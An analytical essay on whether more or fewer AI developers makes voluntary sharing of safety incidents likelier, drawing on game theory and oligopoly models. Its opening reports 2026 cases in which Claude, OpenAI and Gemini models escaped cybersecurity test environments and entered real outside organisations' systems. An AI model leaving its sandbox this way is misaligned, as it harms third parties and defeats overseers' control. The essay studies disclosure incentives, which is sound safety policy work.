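# How the number of AI developers affects voluntary sharing of safety incident information

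## What developers could share, and why their number might matter

A safety incident occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm or acts outside the limits its developer set, whether in testing or in use. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Incident sharing means telling other developers what went wrong and why, so that they can look for the same fault in their own systems. Where no law requires sharing, each developer has to weigh the benefit of helping others, and perhaps being helped in return, against the risk of lost customers, a damaged reputation and legal trouble. Economists have long studied how the number of firms affects choices like this. AI includes both extremes, since a handful of companies train the most capable models and a very large number of developers publish smaller or modified ones.

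In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose to disclose three safety incidents it had found in its own tests. The tests check whether a model can break into computers by giving it a simulated network and asking it to find a hidden piece of data. Irregular, an outside testing firm, supplied some of these exercises. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, and believed this was true. On 21 July its rival OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. Two days later Anthropic began to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Within a day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model had left Irregular's exercise and entered the real systems of an outside organisation. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed.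 On 30 July Anthropic published a full account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and urged other laboratories to make the same search.

Anthropic could probably have kept this quiet for a while. Its closest competitors used test environments with the same fault, so the news was most useful to the firms best placed to profit from Anthropic's embarrassment. Google handled the same problem differently. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, during an Irregular test with the same security flaws. Irregular says that it notified the relevant laboratories in late July. Google confirmed the incidents only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during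 security test*, Google said that the matter did not require public disclosure because the model's safety mechanisms had eventually stopped it.

### Three channels

If Irregular's account is right, the affected laboratories knew of the flaw weeks before the public knew of Google's part in it. A developer can tell its rivals about a flaw without telling the public, or the reverse.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also distinguishes sharing from reporting. Information sharing in this sense is continuous, runs in both directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a government authority. An event that meets set criteria triggers it, and the law usually requires it. (The brief's third term, incident response, covers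 how a developer contains an incident and recovers from it.) The brief has no separate category for public disclosure, although Anthropic chose that channel.

A developer that shares an incident faces different risks depending on whether it tells other developers, the public or an authority. Other developers are the most able to use the information against it, for instance in a pitch to a shared customer, but they may share their own incidents in return. The Forum's members have a voluntary agreement that lets recipients use such information only for listed safety and security purposes. It is meant to let them learn from an incident without using it to compete. Public disclosure reaches rivals too, along with customers, investors and the lawyers of anyone the incident hurt. It also lets firms that have never shared anything learn from the incident. An authority sells no competing product,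 so the competitive loss should be small as long as it keeps the report confidential. The developer instead risks an investigation or a penalty.

Sharing information through one channel can have consequences for a developer in another. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the value of sharing falls quickly once participants fear penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability, and that firms will hold back if taking part in a sharing scheme triggers a duty to report. It would leave near misses largely to voluntary channels, because many fall below any sensible threshold for a formal report. Much of what developers could learn from one another may therefore never reach a regulator, which is one reason to study voluntary sharing.

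Developers have many incidents to learn from. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026. The public record is much smaller. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger in which Manifold Security, a cybersecurity company, has collected 59 publicly reported cases of AI agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The two counts use different definitions, so their ratio means little. In the ledger, the median time from the first such action to disclosure was 70 days, and only 24% of the cases came with a full account of the root cause, which is the part that another developer needs.

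### The collective action problem

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, defined an incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm, including near misses. They observed that the drawbacks of sharing, such as bad publicity, fall on the organisation that shares, while everyone who learns from the incident benefits. Developers left to themselves therefore report their successes, which gives regulators and users a skewed picture of the risks.

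A year later, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) added in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that fear for its reputation deters a developer from sharing incidents especially when it cannot trust its competitors to share similar ones. They called this a classic collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, yet each sees an advantage in not doing so.

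In the 2020 version, a developer loses the same amount by sharing whatever its rivals do, but the condition added in 2021 makes the loss depend on them. A company that alone admits to a runaway agent looks careless, but if six companies admit to one each, customers have little reason to leave any of them for another. The loss may therefore shrink as more firms join, and a group could find it easier to continue sharing than to start.

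Both papers suggest that a neutral third party collect incident reports and remove the names. Removing names probably protects developers less when there are few of them. If there were six firms and perhaps four used a particular testing vendor, the others could often guess which firm had reported an incident involving that vendor.

The argument about trust is older still, and was first made about spending on safety rather than sharing incident information. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued that companies in a technological race might spend too little on safety because the time and money could go into speed. A company is more likely to keep up its safety work, they argued, when it is confident that competitors are doing the same. They listed four other conditions that help: a large gain when all cooperate, a small loss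 for a firm that cooperates alone, a small gain for a firm that exploits the others' cooperation, and a heavy loss when nobody cooperates. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), notes that trust can spiral up or down, since one firm's withdrawal gives the next a reason to withdraw.

All of this applies fairly well to incidents, except that a company can show others the safety tests it has run but cannot easily show that it has disclosed every incident. Brundage and colleagues conceded that proving complete sharing would need some additional mechanism.

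### Sharing as a game

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can keep others from using it. A published incident report meets both conditions. A report shared only within a sharing pool, a group whose members agree to exchange such information, meets only the first, because the pool can exclude outsiders. In both settings, a firm can free ride by reading what others share while concealing its own incidents.

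A table with invented figures shows why firms may be tempted not to share. Suppose two firms each have one incident a year. A firm that shares its incident loses 2 in business and reputation, and the other firm gains 3 by avoiding accidents.

| | Firm B shares | Firm B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A shares** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 3 |
| **Firm A conceals** | A gets 3, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

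If developer B shares, developer A gets 3 by concealing and 1 by sharing. If B conceals, A gets 0 by concealing and −2 by sharing. A therefore does better to conceal whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both conceal and get 0, although each would get 1 if both shared.

Trusting the other firm does not make sharing the better choice here, which is a difficulty for the 2019 argument. Askell and colleagues assume that a firm cooperates when cooperating has the higher expected payoff. Let *t* be the probability A assigns to B sharing. A's expected payoff is *t* × 1 + (1 − *t*) × (−2), or 3*t* − 2, if it shares, and 3*t* if it conceals. Concealing is better by 2 whatever the value of *t*, so A would conceal even if it were certain that B would share.

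Trust starts to matter once something reduces the gain from free riding. Suppose that a firm that conceals while the other shares now loses 3, because customers or fellow members find out and punish it. Its payoff drops from 3 to 0, so concealing brings 0 whatever the other firm does. Sharing is then better whenever 3*t* − 2 is above 0, that is, when A thinks it more than two-thirds likely that B will share. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each go after a hare if they doubt the others. It has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone shares and one in which no one does. The claim that developers cooperate when they expect others to cooperate applies to stag hunts, and whether incident sharing is one depends on what happens to firms that conceal.

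Repetition can produce the change without outside punishment. In a repeated game, the same firms face the same choice repeatedly, and each can respond to what the other did before. How much this matters to a firm depends on its discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose both firms share every year, and each will stop for good if the other conceals. A firm that keeps sharing earns 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A firm that conceals earns 3 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is more profitable when δ is above two-thirds (the match with the earlier threshold is a coincidence of the figures).

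The calculation assumes many more rounds. Askell and colleagues note that if AI progress is rapid enough, responsible development may look more like a single game than a repeated one, since a firm that expects to be far ahead next year has little need for its rivals' goodwill. The calculation also assumes that the other firm notices concealment at once, but an incident inside a company's own test environment may stay hidden for months or forever.

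People can still disagree about how to interpret a known incident. Askell and colleagues admit that real agreements often have no clear line between keeping and breaking them, and Google's conduct is an example. A competitor could interpret Google's silence over the summer as concealment, or as an honest judgment that there was nothing to announce because the agent had stopped by itself.

### Few and many

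In AI today, "few" means about half a dozen. The Frontier Model Forum has piloted its sharing arrangement among six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It hopes to bring in other frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models), so the total number of frontier developers is slightly higher than six. Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, is not among the six.

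"Many" is harder to define. Some developers, including Alibaba, publish their models' trained parameters. Anyone can download these open-weight models, alter them and publish the results as derivatives. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models on its platform in 2025. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models, with some 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing every day in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, according to Fortune (2026), about twice Hugging Face's figure. The company may be including copies published elsewhere or counting more loosely.

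None of these figures counts releasers, the people and firms that publish models and would have to decide whether to share an incident. One account can publish many models. For example, Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-adapt builds, ranks third among the sources of derivatives in the Hugging Face report. The number of releasers must therefore be well below the number of models, though it is almost certainly still in the thousands.

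Going from six developers to thousands could affect a developer's decision to disclose an incident by changing three things. The first is its share of the benefit, meaning how much of the industry-wide safety improvement from a disclosure goes to the firm that made it. The second is rival gain, or what competitors gain when a firm admits to an incident. The third is how easily other developers can detect and punish concealment. Some of these changes could encourage disclosure while others discourage it.

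The number of developers is also easy to confuse with the intensity of competition, by which economists mean roughly how much a firm stands to gain by getting ahead of its nearest rival. Two companies that are closely matched and want the same customers can compete harder than fifty that each serve a niche. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because each then has more to gain by exploiting a cooperative rival. They expect it to be harder again when the companies feel enmity towards one another, because losing to that rival hurts more. Both conditions can arise among only a few companies. The Forum has just six members, which should help them to watch one another, but several sell very similar products to the same buyers, which should make each more reluctant to share bad news with the others. Many releasers, by contrast, give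 their models away and have no customers to lose. Anyone who compared the two groups only by size would wrongly attribute the effects of these other differences to the number of developers.

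## Models of a single decision to disclose

An accident at one AI developer can cost the others money too, for instance when customers put off buying AI products or a government tightens the rules for everyone. A developer that shares an incident may therefore benefit even if no rival shares anything in return, because sharing makes accidents at other developers less likely. The size of that benefit depends on how many developers there are.

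### The discloser's share of the benefit

Suppose that an industry has N equal firms. Each accounts for 1/N of the risk of an accident, and each bears 1/N of the industry-wide loss when an accident happens anywhere. One firm has discovered a fault that all of them have. If every firm learned the lesson, the expected industry-wide loss would fall by 90. The firm that discovered the fault will repair its own systems whether or not it tells anyone, so sharing removes only the other firms' part of the risk, which is worth 90(N − 1)/N. The firm keeps 1/N of that saving, because it bears 1/N of any loss. Its gain from sharing is therefore

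90(N − 1)/N².

The table sets this gain against two kinds of cost.

| Number of firms | Gain from sharing | Net gain if sharing costs 10 | Net gain if sharing costs 60/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 2.9 | −7.1 | 0.9 |

Some costs are about the same for a firm of any size, such as having engineers reconstruct what happened and lawyers read the account before it goes out. If this work costs 10, a firm shares when it is one of three or six, but not when it is one of 30. The 30 firms together would save 87 by spending 10, but none of them has a reason to do it.

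Other costs grow with the firm. A developer with a third of the market has more customers to lose than one with a thirtieth. If the cost is 60/N, it falls from 20 with three firms to 10 with six and 2 with 30. Each firm is now indifferent to sharing when there are three, and has a small reason to share when there are six or 30. Relative to its size, a firm among 30 gains the most. The advantage of having few firms in this example therefore comes from the fixed cost.

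The example also assumes that the total risk stays the same however many firms there are. Suppose instead that every firm adds its own risk, and that each firm that learns the lesson lowers the expected loss by 30. The gain from sharing then rises with the number of firms. It is 30(N − 1)/N, or 20 with three firms, 25 with six and 29 with 30. Neither assumption fits AI exactly. Ten thousand hobbyists who adapt the same open-weight model add some risk, but surely less than ten thousand frontier developers would.

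Rival gain also changes with the number of firms. If the customers who leave the discloser spread evenly over its N − 1 rivals, each rival gets half of them in an industry of three and about 3% in an industry of 30. The discloser loses the same number of customers either way, but a rival that expects to get half of them has more reason to bring up the incident in sales meetings than one that expects 3%. The size of each rival's gain matters most to a developer that worries about falling behind one particular competitor.

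In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that as a group grows, a member who acts for everyone gets a smaller fraction of the total benefit, and the group falls further short of what would serve it best. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to act alone. In somewhat larger groups, no member gains enough to do so, but members can still notice who contributes. In the largest groups, which he called "latent", members don't notice who contributes, and they contribute only if they get something extra for themselves or someone compels them. With a fixed cost of 10, the industries of three and six are privileged and the industry of 30 is not.

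Olson's definition depends on the largest member, so a simple count of firms can mislead. A firm with a share *s* of the industry's risk and losses gains 90*s*(1 − *s*) from sharing, which exceeds 10 once *s* is above about 13%. In an industry of 30, a firm with a 20% share would gain 14.4 and so would still share incidents, while the other 29 would benefit and contribute nothing. AI may be a little like this, in that a large developer could have enough reason to publish an account that thousands of small releasers read, even if none of them would ever publish one.

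### Two competitors who set prices

The example leaves out that firms also respond to one another's news when they set prices. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) modelled this response for computer security breaches in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*. They had in mind the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, industry bodies that the US government promoted so that companies would tell one another about attacks.

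Gal-Or and Ghose model a market with two firms that sell similar but not identical products. Each firm first decides how much to invest in security and what fraction of its breach information to share, then sets its price. Sharing affects demand in two ways. News of the breach may leak out and make the sharing firm lose customers, which Gal-Or and Ghose call a leakage cost. Sharing also raises demand for the other firm's product, because customers have more confidence in both firms when they know that the firms cooperate on security.

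Sharing can benefit a firm through prices, even though the first effect hurts the firm and the second helps its rival. A rival that faces more demand raises its price, and the sharing firm can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. This gain outweighs the loss from leakage only when the firm shares a small amount, so each firm shares some information but never all of it.

Let *b*₁ measure how strongly a firm's sales respond to its own price and *b*₂ how strongly they respond to its rival's. The closer *b*₂ is to *b*₁, the more readily customers substitute one product for the other. Let *t* be the firm's investment in security and *d* the strength of the confidence effect. Each firm shares up to the point where

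2*b*₁ × (rise in its own leakage cost) − *b*₂ × (fall in its rival's leakage cost) = *b*₂*dt*,

with both changes measured for a small increase in sharing. The rival's leakage cost falls because some of the customers who leave one firm go to the other. If *b*₂ is zero, the two firms in effect serve separate markets. The right-hand side is then zero, and neither firm shares.

An example with invented figures shows how much substitutability can matter. The leakage cost is *s*ᵢ² − 0.25*s*ⱼ² − 0.25*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ, one of the forms Gal-Or and Ghose allow, where *s*ᵢ is the firm's own sharing and *s*ⱼ is its rival's. If *b*₁, *d* and *t* are all 1, each firm shares a fraction *b*₂/(3.5 − 0.75*b*₂) of its information, which is 6% when *b*₂ is 0.2 and 28% when *b*₂ is 0.8. In the full model, the firms also choose their investment, and both investment and sharing increase with substitutability as long as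 one firm's investment does not take too many customers from the other.

Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that sharing is worth more in more competitive industries. Their model always has two firms, so "more competitive" means that the two compete more intensely, not that there are more competitors. They discuss the number of firms only in a footnote, where they assert that firms gain more from sharing when there are fewer of them. They reason that a monopolist profits more from a cost-saving innovation than one of two competitors does. From the model itself, they show that larger firms share more. Adding firms to a market of fixed size would make each firm smaller, which should reduce sharing, but it might also intensify price competition, which increases sharing in this model. The model doesn't determine which effect would be larger.

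The result also holds only if the confidence effect is positive. If one firm's news makes customers warier of both firms, *d* is negative and the only symmetric equilibrium has no sharing. News of an AI agent that escaped from a test could plausibly have either effect on customers.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003), published two years earlier, also models two firms but reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In the model, if one firm shares what it has learned, part of its security spending also helps the other, and the value of that spending to the firm itself doesn't change. If both firms share, each can reach any given level of security at lower cost. Each spends less than before, so its actual level of security may rise or fall, but both firms are better off. Each would do better still, however, by taking the other's information and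 withholding its own. Gordon and colleagues argue that without some added incentive, firms will break a sharing agreement and spend too little on security.

They found free riding even though their model assumes that a firm's profit does not depend on whether its competitor suffers a breach. They note that a firm that did profit from its competitor's breaches would have one more reason to withhold information. Free riding therefore requires only that a firm gain nothing from its own sharing, not that firms compete for customers.

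In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a firm that discloses does benefit, because its rival charges a higher price. That could happen among frontier developers, who sell similar services to many of the same businesses. A developer that gives its models away has no price to raise, so its position is closer to the one Gordon and colleagues describe.

### Sharing market information among many firms

Long before anyone modelled security breaches, economists modelled whether competitors would want to share information about their market, for example through a trade association. Several of these models allow any number of firms.

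Li (1985), in *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing*, modeled *n* firms in Cournot competition, where each firm chooses how much to produce. None knows exactly how strong demand will be, but each will receive a private estimate. Before it arrives, each firm commits to share all, some or none of its information with the others. Li proved that every firm chooses to share none, however many firms there are. Gal-Or had reached the same result for two firms. A firm that tells its rivals to expect strong demand leads them to produce more, and their extra output lowers the price when the firm has the most to sell.

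Li also showed that the incentive to conceal approaches zero as the number of firms grows, and that in a large enough market any amount of sharing is consistent with equilibrium. But each firm's profit also approaches zero, so there is less to gain or lose from any decision. Relative to that profit, pooling becomes less attractive as the industry grows. With the slope of demand and the precision of all the information set to 1, Li's formulas imply that a firm in an industry of three earns 16% less profit from its information when every firm pools than when none does. The reduction is 29% with six firms and 45% with 30.

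Raith brought nearly all the earlier models together in *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, a 1993 working paper published in final form in 1996. Currarini and Feri survey his results in *Information sharing in oligopoly*. When the information is about a condition all firms face, such as total demand, an agreement to share all of it is profitable if the firms' products are different enough. On a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones, sharing among *n* firms is always profitable below 2/(*n* + 1) and never profitable above 2/(√*n* + 1). Between those values, the outcome depends on the other parameters.

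| Number of firms | Pooling always pays below | Pooling never pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Six firms whose products score 0.4 might or might not profit from an industry-wide agreement to pool information, and thirty such firms would not. But when the information is about conditions specific to each firm, such as its own costs, pooling is profitable for any number of firms. The kind of information therefore matters at least as much as the number of firms.

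Private deals between two firms can work in the opposite way. In *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (2007), Currarini and Feri let any pair of firms swap estimates and keep them from everyone else. Different firms' estimates tend to err in the same direction, so two firms that share can better guess what the others have seen and how much they will produce, while the others learn nothing. This advantage increases with the number of outsiders. If the products score below two-thirds on the substitutability scale, some pair always wants to share. If the products are closer substitutes, there may need to be more firms before any pair wants to share, and for nearly identical products the estimates must also be strongly correlated. In an example with three firms, two share and leave out the third, although it would like to join.

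With more firms, an industry-wide agreement to share information about demand is harder to sustain, and a private deal between two firms is more attractive. This result may not apply directly to AI developers, because information about accidents differs from information about demand in several ways.

The first difference is that a demand estimate is valuable because it helps a firm decide how much to produce, while an incident report is valuable because it prevents accidents. The models of market information do not include accidents at one firm that harm the others. In Currarini and Feri's private deals, firms get the extra benefit from predicting what outsiders will produce. Two AI developers that share information about a testing vendor may well learn that a third probably has the same fault, but knowing this does not make their own systems safer.

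The firms in these models commit to sharing or withholding information before they know what it will be. Members of a sharing pool may do the same when they sign its agreement, but a developer that has just had an incident already knows how embarrassing it is. An incident is also nearly always bad news about the firm that had it, whereas an estimate of demand can be favourable or unfavourable.

The largest difference is probably that most of this literature, as Gordon and colleagues point out, assumes that members tell the truth or that the association can check. They cite one exception, a 1993 paper by Ziv, in which firms are supposed to share their costs. Each firm has a reason to understate its costs, so that competitors will expect it to produce a lot and will leave it more of the market. Ziv's remedy is a fee that falls as the reported cost rises, which makes it expensive to pose as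 a low-cost producer. A firm that wants to hide an incident can say that nothing happened, which is easier than lying about a number.

### What customers infer from silence

A developer deciding whether to disclose publicly also has to consider what customers will infer from its silence. Under some conditions, staying silent does not protect it.

Suppose five developers had 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 incidents last year. Each can prove its own number at no cost. Customers know the five numbers but not which developer had which. If everyone stays silent, customers assume each developer had the average, 2. The developers with 0 and 1 then do better by publishing. Customers can now work out that the three silent developers had an average of 3, so the developer with 2 publishes as well. The average for the remaining two is 3.5, so the developer with 3 publishes too. Only the developer with 4 stays silent,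 and customers can work out its number anyway. Economists call this process unravelling.

Board (2009) showed in *Competition and Disclosure* that pressure from competitors can keep disclosure from spreading beyond firms with high-quality products. Hotz and Xiao (2006) described how disclosure can reduce every firm's profit. Customers who know more about products may become more willing to switch to a cheaper one, which pushes prices down. For some patterns of customer taste, a firm may therefore prefer silence even if disclosure is free and its own product is good.

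Other results differ on whether competition increases disclosure. In *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) studied two firms for which disclosure is costly, and expected them to disclose more as a cartel than as competitors. Janssen and Teteryatnikova, whose abstract Sokol posted on a competition-policy site, found that competition can restore unravelling when products differ in the tastes they suit rather than in quality. Like Gal-Or and Ghose, Levin and colleagues varied how strongly two firms compete but kept the number of firms fixed.

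For AI incidents, unravelling has a more basic problem, since a developer can hardly prove that it had no incidents. It may not know whether it had any, as Anthropic did not until it searched its old test runs. Currarini and Feri mention a 2005 paper by Jansen in which unravelling may fail when outsiders are unsure whether a firm has any information to disclose. Similarly, a customer who hears nothing from an AI developer does not know whether the developer has nothing to report, has not looked, or is hiding something.

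The number of developers could matter here, although none of these models tests whether it does. After OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts in July 2026, a business customer could reasonably wonder about incidents at the few other companies that train comparable models. Customers don't expect an annual account of incidents from each of several thousand releasers, so one releaser's silence gives them little reason for suspicion. The pressure to disclose may therefore be stronger among a few well-known developers, but it would still come from customers, who cannot see what happened in a test environment.

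### Models of the race to build AI

Two models from 2026 deal directly with the number of AI developers. In both, the winner of a race to build much more capable AI takes a valuable prize, and a catastrophe would hurt all the competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks. Safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If a fixed amount of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms trying to build it, but they still race. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition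 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, fixes each laboratory's safety work at 5% of its computing power and lets it choose how much of the rest to use for research. More research brings the laboratory to its goal sooner and, over the relevant range, raises the risk of catastrophe. Each laboratory contributes 1/N of the industry's risk, but a catastrophe at any of them wipes out the future profits of all. A laboratory deciding whether to slow down therefore counts only 1/N of the risk that its speed adds for the whole industry. The same fraction made the gain from sharing small in an industry of 30.

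Gan calculates how much risk one month of delay must remove before a laboratory accepts the delay. If a common rule bound all the laboratories, the threshold would be *r*, the rate at which they discount future profits. For a laboratory that races, it is

N*r* + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much an early arrival improves the chance of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With *r* at 0.25% a month, the threshold is about 5% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Two laboratories put 11% of their computing power into research, three put in 50%, and four go to the maximum of 95%. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%.

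These probabilities are illustrations, not predictions. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three laboratories would put half of their computing power into research. The direction of the effect is more informative, but it also depends on how risk grows with the number of laboratories. If each additional laboratory adds a fixed amount of risk, instead of all laboratories dividing the same total, each can put a smaller share of its computing power into research as more join. Total risk still rises with the number of laboratories in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one laboratory to five. The direction of the effect in the sharing example also depended on the assumption about total risk.

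With three laboratories, the 1/N effect and discounting together account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points in the threshold, and the contest for the prize accounts for the rest. By analogy, a developer deciding whether to share an incident might care more about what its rivals would gain than about its own small share of the collective benefit. Gan warns, however, that the split results largely from how he fitted the model.

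The two models also differ on what happens when one firm holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, this happens only if the prize is large enough. With N laboratories that start out level, the prize must be worth more than N(N − 2) times what each would have without winning, which is 3 times for three laboratories and 24 times for six. Below that threshold, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up. If Gan's model is right, a developer would find it harder to lead by example in a larger field.

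Neither model includes a decision to tell others about an incident. Firms choose speed and, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, how much to spend on safety. The models do not imply that firms under pressure to hurry will also hide their accidents. If a catastrophe at any laboratory would ruin them all, each has a strong reason to warn the others about a dangerous fault, but the warning might also save a competitor weeks of work and help it win. Gan considers a different kind of publication, in which every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about how to make models more capable. Nobody can then get ahead, and the laboratories slow to the pace that a common rule would set. This result does not carry over to incident reports, which leave most of a laboratory's lead intact.

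*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) comes closer to the subject by modelling two firms that decide when to release a technology that may be unsafe. If one firm releases early, the whole market learns whether its technology is safe. The other firm also learns something about its own technology, because the two are related. It may therefore wait for its rival to release first, unless the advantage of being first is so large that both release early. The waiting firm free rides on safety information, but the first firm never decides whether to share that information, because in the model everyone finds out as soon as something goes wrong. In several of the 2026 incidents, by contrast, outsiders knew nothing until the developer disclosed them or a newspaper reported them.

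### What a single decision leaves out

In all of these models, nobody can respond to a firm that conceals an incident. In the earlier example of 30 firms, sharing costs 10. Suppose each firm has one incident a year, and each incident holds a different lesson, again worth 90 if everyone learns it. If all 30 share, each firm gains 2.9 from every incident, or 87 in total, which leaves 77 after the cost of its own report. A firm that conceals its incident while the other 29 share saves the 10 but forgoes 2.9, so it ends the year with 84.1, or 7.1 more than if it had shared.

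The same firm has 84.1 to lose if the others stop sharing because of what it did, while a firm that conceals in an industry of three has only 40 to lose. Each firm in the larger group has less reason to share on its own but more reason to want the arrangement to continue, and a model with a single decision captures only the first of these effects. It also cannot show whether the other firms would discover the concealment, which is where Olson expected small and large groups to differ most, or whether 29 firms would give up a useful source of warnings to punish one member. Both depend on what firms do when they deal with each other again.

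## Models of repeated sharing, sanctions and reputation

Firms that share information repeatedly can base each disclosure on what the others did before. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, modelled repeated sharing among any number of firms, N, with cybersecurity breaches in mind. In every round, each firm either discloses its security information in full or conceals some of it. In their simplest example, a firm that discloses gives every other firm a benefit G and incurs a loss L, which covers the work of writing the report as well as lost business and reputation.

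If *z* other firms disclose, a firm gets *z*G by concealing and *z*G − L by disclosing. Concealing is always better by L, so nobody discloses in a single round. If everyone disclosed, each firm would get (N − 1)G − L instead of zero, so the game is an N-player prisoner's dilemma when (N − 1)G exceeds L. A firm in this model gains nothing from its own report, unlike one that suffers when accidents happen elsewhere in its industry, so it will share only if it expects future rounds.

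Members can respond to concealment only if they notice it. Naghizadeh and Liu argue that members will never notice it reliably, because the pool exists to bring out information that outsiders cannot verify. They imagine an assessor, such as a government body or a research group, that examines every firm after each round and publishes a verdict. The assessor has probability α of flagging a firm that concealed something and probability ε of flagging a firm that disclosed everything. They assume that α is above one half and ε is small.

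A false alarm can arise when outsiders find a flaw that the firm had missed. Naghizadeh and Liu expect this to be rare, since a firm can see more of its own systems than outsiders. It may be more common in AI. For example, if one of the organisations whose systems Claude had entered had complained before Anthropic searched its old test runs, an assessor could reasonably have flagged Anthropic for concealment.

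For two firms, they work out how large the penalties must be. When the assessor flags only one firm, that firm loses some future profit and the other gains it. If the rules treat both firms alike, the required penalty is L/(α − ε). Concealing saves a firm L but raises its chance of being flagged by α − ε, so this penalty just offsets the saving. With L at 0.8, α at 0.9 and ε at 0.02, the penalty is 0.91. If α were only 0.05, it would have to be 27. The flagged firm might serve its penalty by sharing for a while without receiving anything. Because the other firm gains what the flagged firm loses, a false alarm is unfair to the flagged firm but does not reduce the two firms' combined profit.

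Without an assessor, the firms could report their own suspicions on a shared platform. A firm might accuse a rival falsely, so this version makes each firm's future payoff independent of its own accusations. A firm then gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. The arrangement needs at least three firms, because if the pool has to decide which of two members concealed something, only the other members can serve as witnesses. A pool of three has one witness, a pool of six has four and a pool of 30 has 28.

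Naghizadeh and Liu prove that with either arrangement, firms can sustain nearly complete sharing if they are "sufficiently patient". For any N, some discount factor below 1 is high enough. They do not say how high the discount factor must be or how this threshold changes with N, and they leave the effect of α and ε on the threshold to later work. They also assume that monitoring costs nothing. Calculating the effect of the number of firms requires choosing a particular punishment.

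### How patient the members must be

The simplest punishment is that any detected concealment ends sharing for good. Let B be what one firm gains from everything the others share, and let *p* be the detection probability, the chance that the other members find out about a concealment. Leave false alarms aside for the moment. A member that shares in every round earns B − L each time. If it conceals once, it saves L now, but with probability *p* it loses B − L in every later round. That stream of losses is worth δ(B − L)/(1 − δ) today, so the member shares if

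L ≤ *p*δ(B − L)/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ L/(L + *p*(B − L)).

The number of firms matters here only through B and *p*. The table sets G to 1 and L to 0.8. If lessons add up, each report is worth 1 to every other member, so B is N − 1. If lessons overlap, the first report a firm reads is worth 1, the next 0.5, the next 0.25 and so on, so B is 2(1 − 0.5^(N−1)) and never exceeds 2. The chance of detection is either 1 in every pool or falls from 1 with three firms to 0.4 with six and 0.05 with 30.

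| Lowest discount factor that sustains sharing | 3 firms | 6 firms | 30 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons add up, detection certain | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Lessons add up, detection falls | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Lessons overlap, detection certain | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Lessons overlap, detection falls | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

If lessons don't overlap and concealment is always detected, sharing is much easier to sustain in a larger pool. A concealer saves 0.8 whatever the pool's size, but it stands to lose 29 lessons a round in a pool of 30 firms, compared with two in a pool of three. *The effect of group size on public good provision* (Pecorino, 1999) reports the same pattern in a more general model, where the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation falls towards zero as the group grows, provided the amount of the good stays fixed. If lessons overlap, expanding the pool beyond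 six firms adds little to this advantage, because another 24 firms add only 0.06 to what each member learns.

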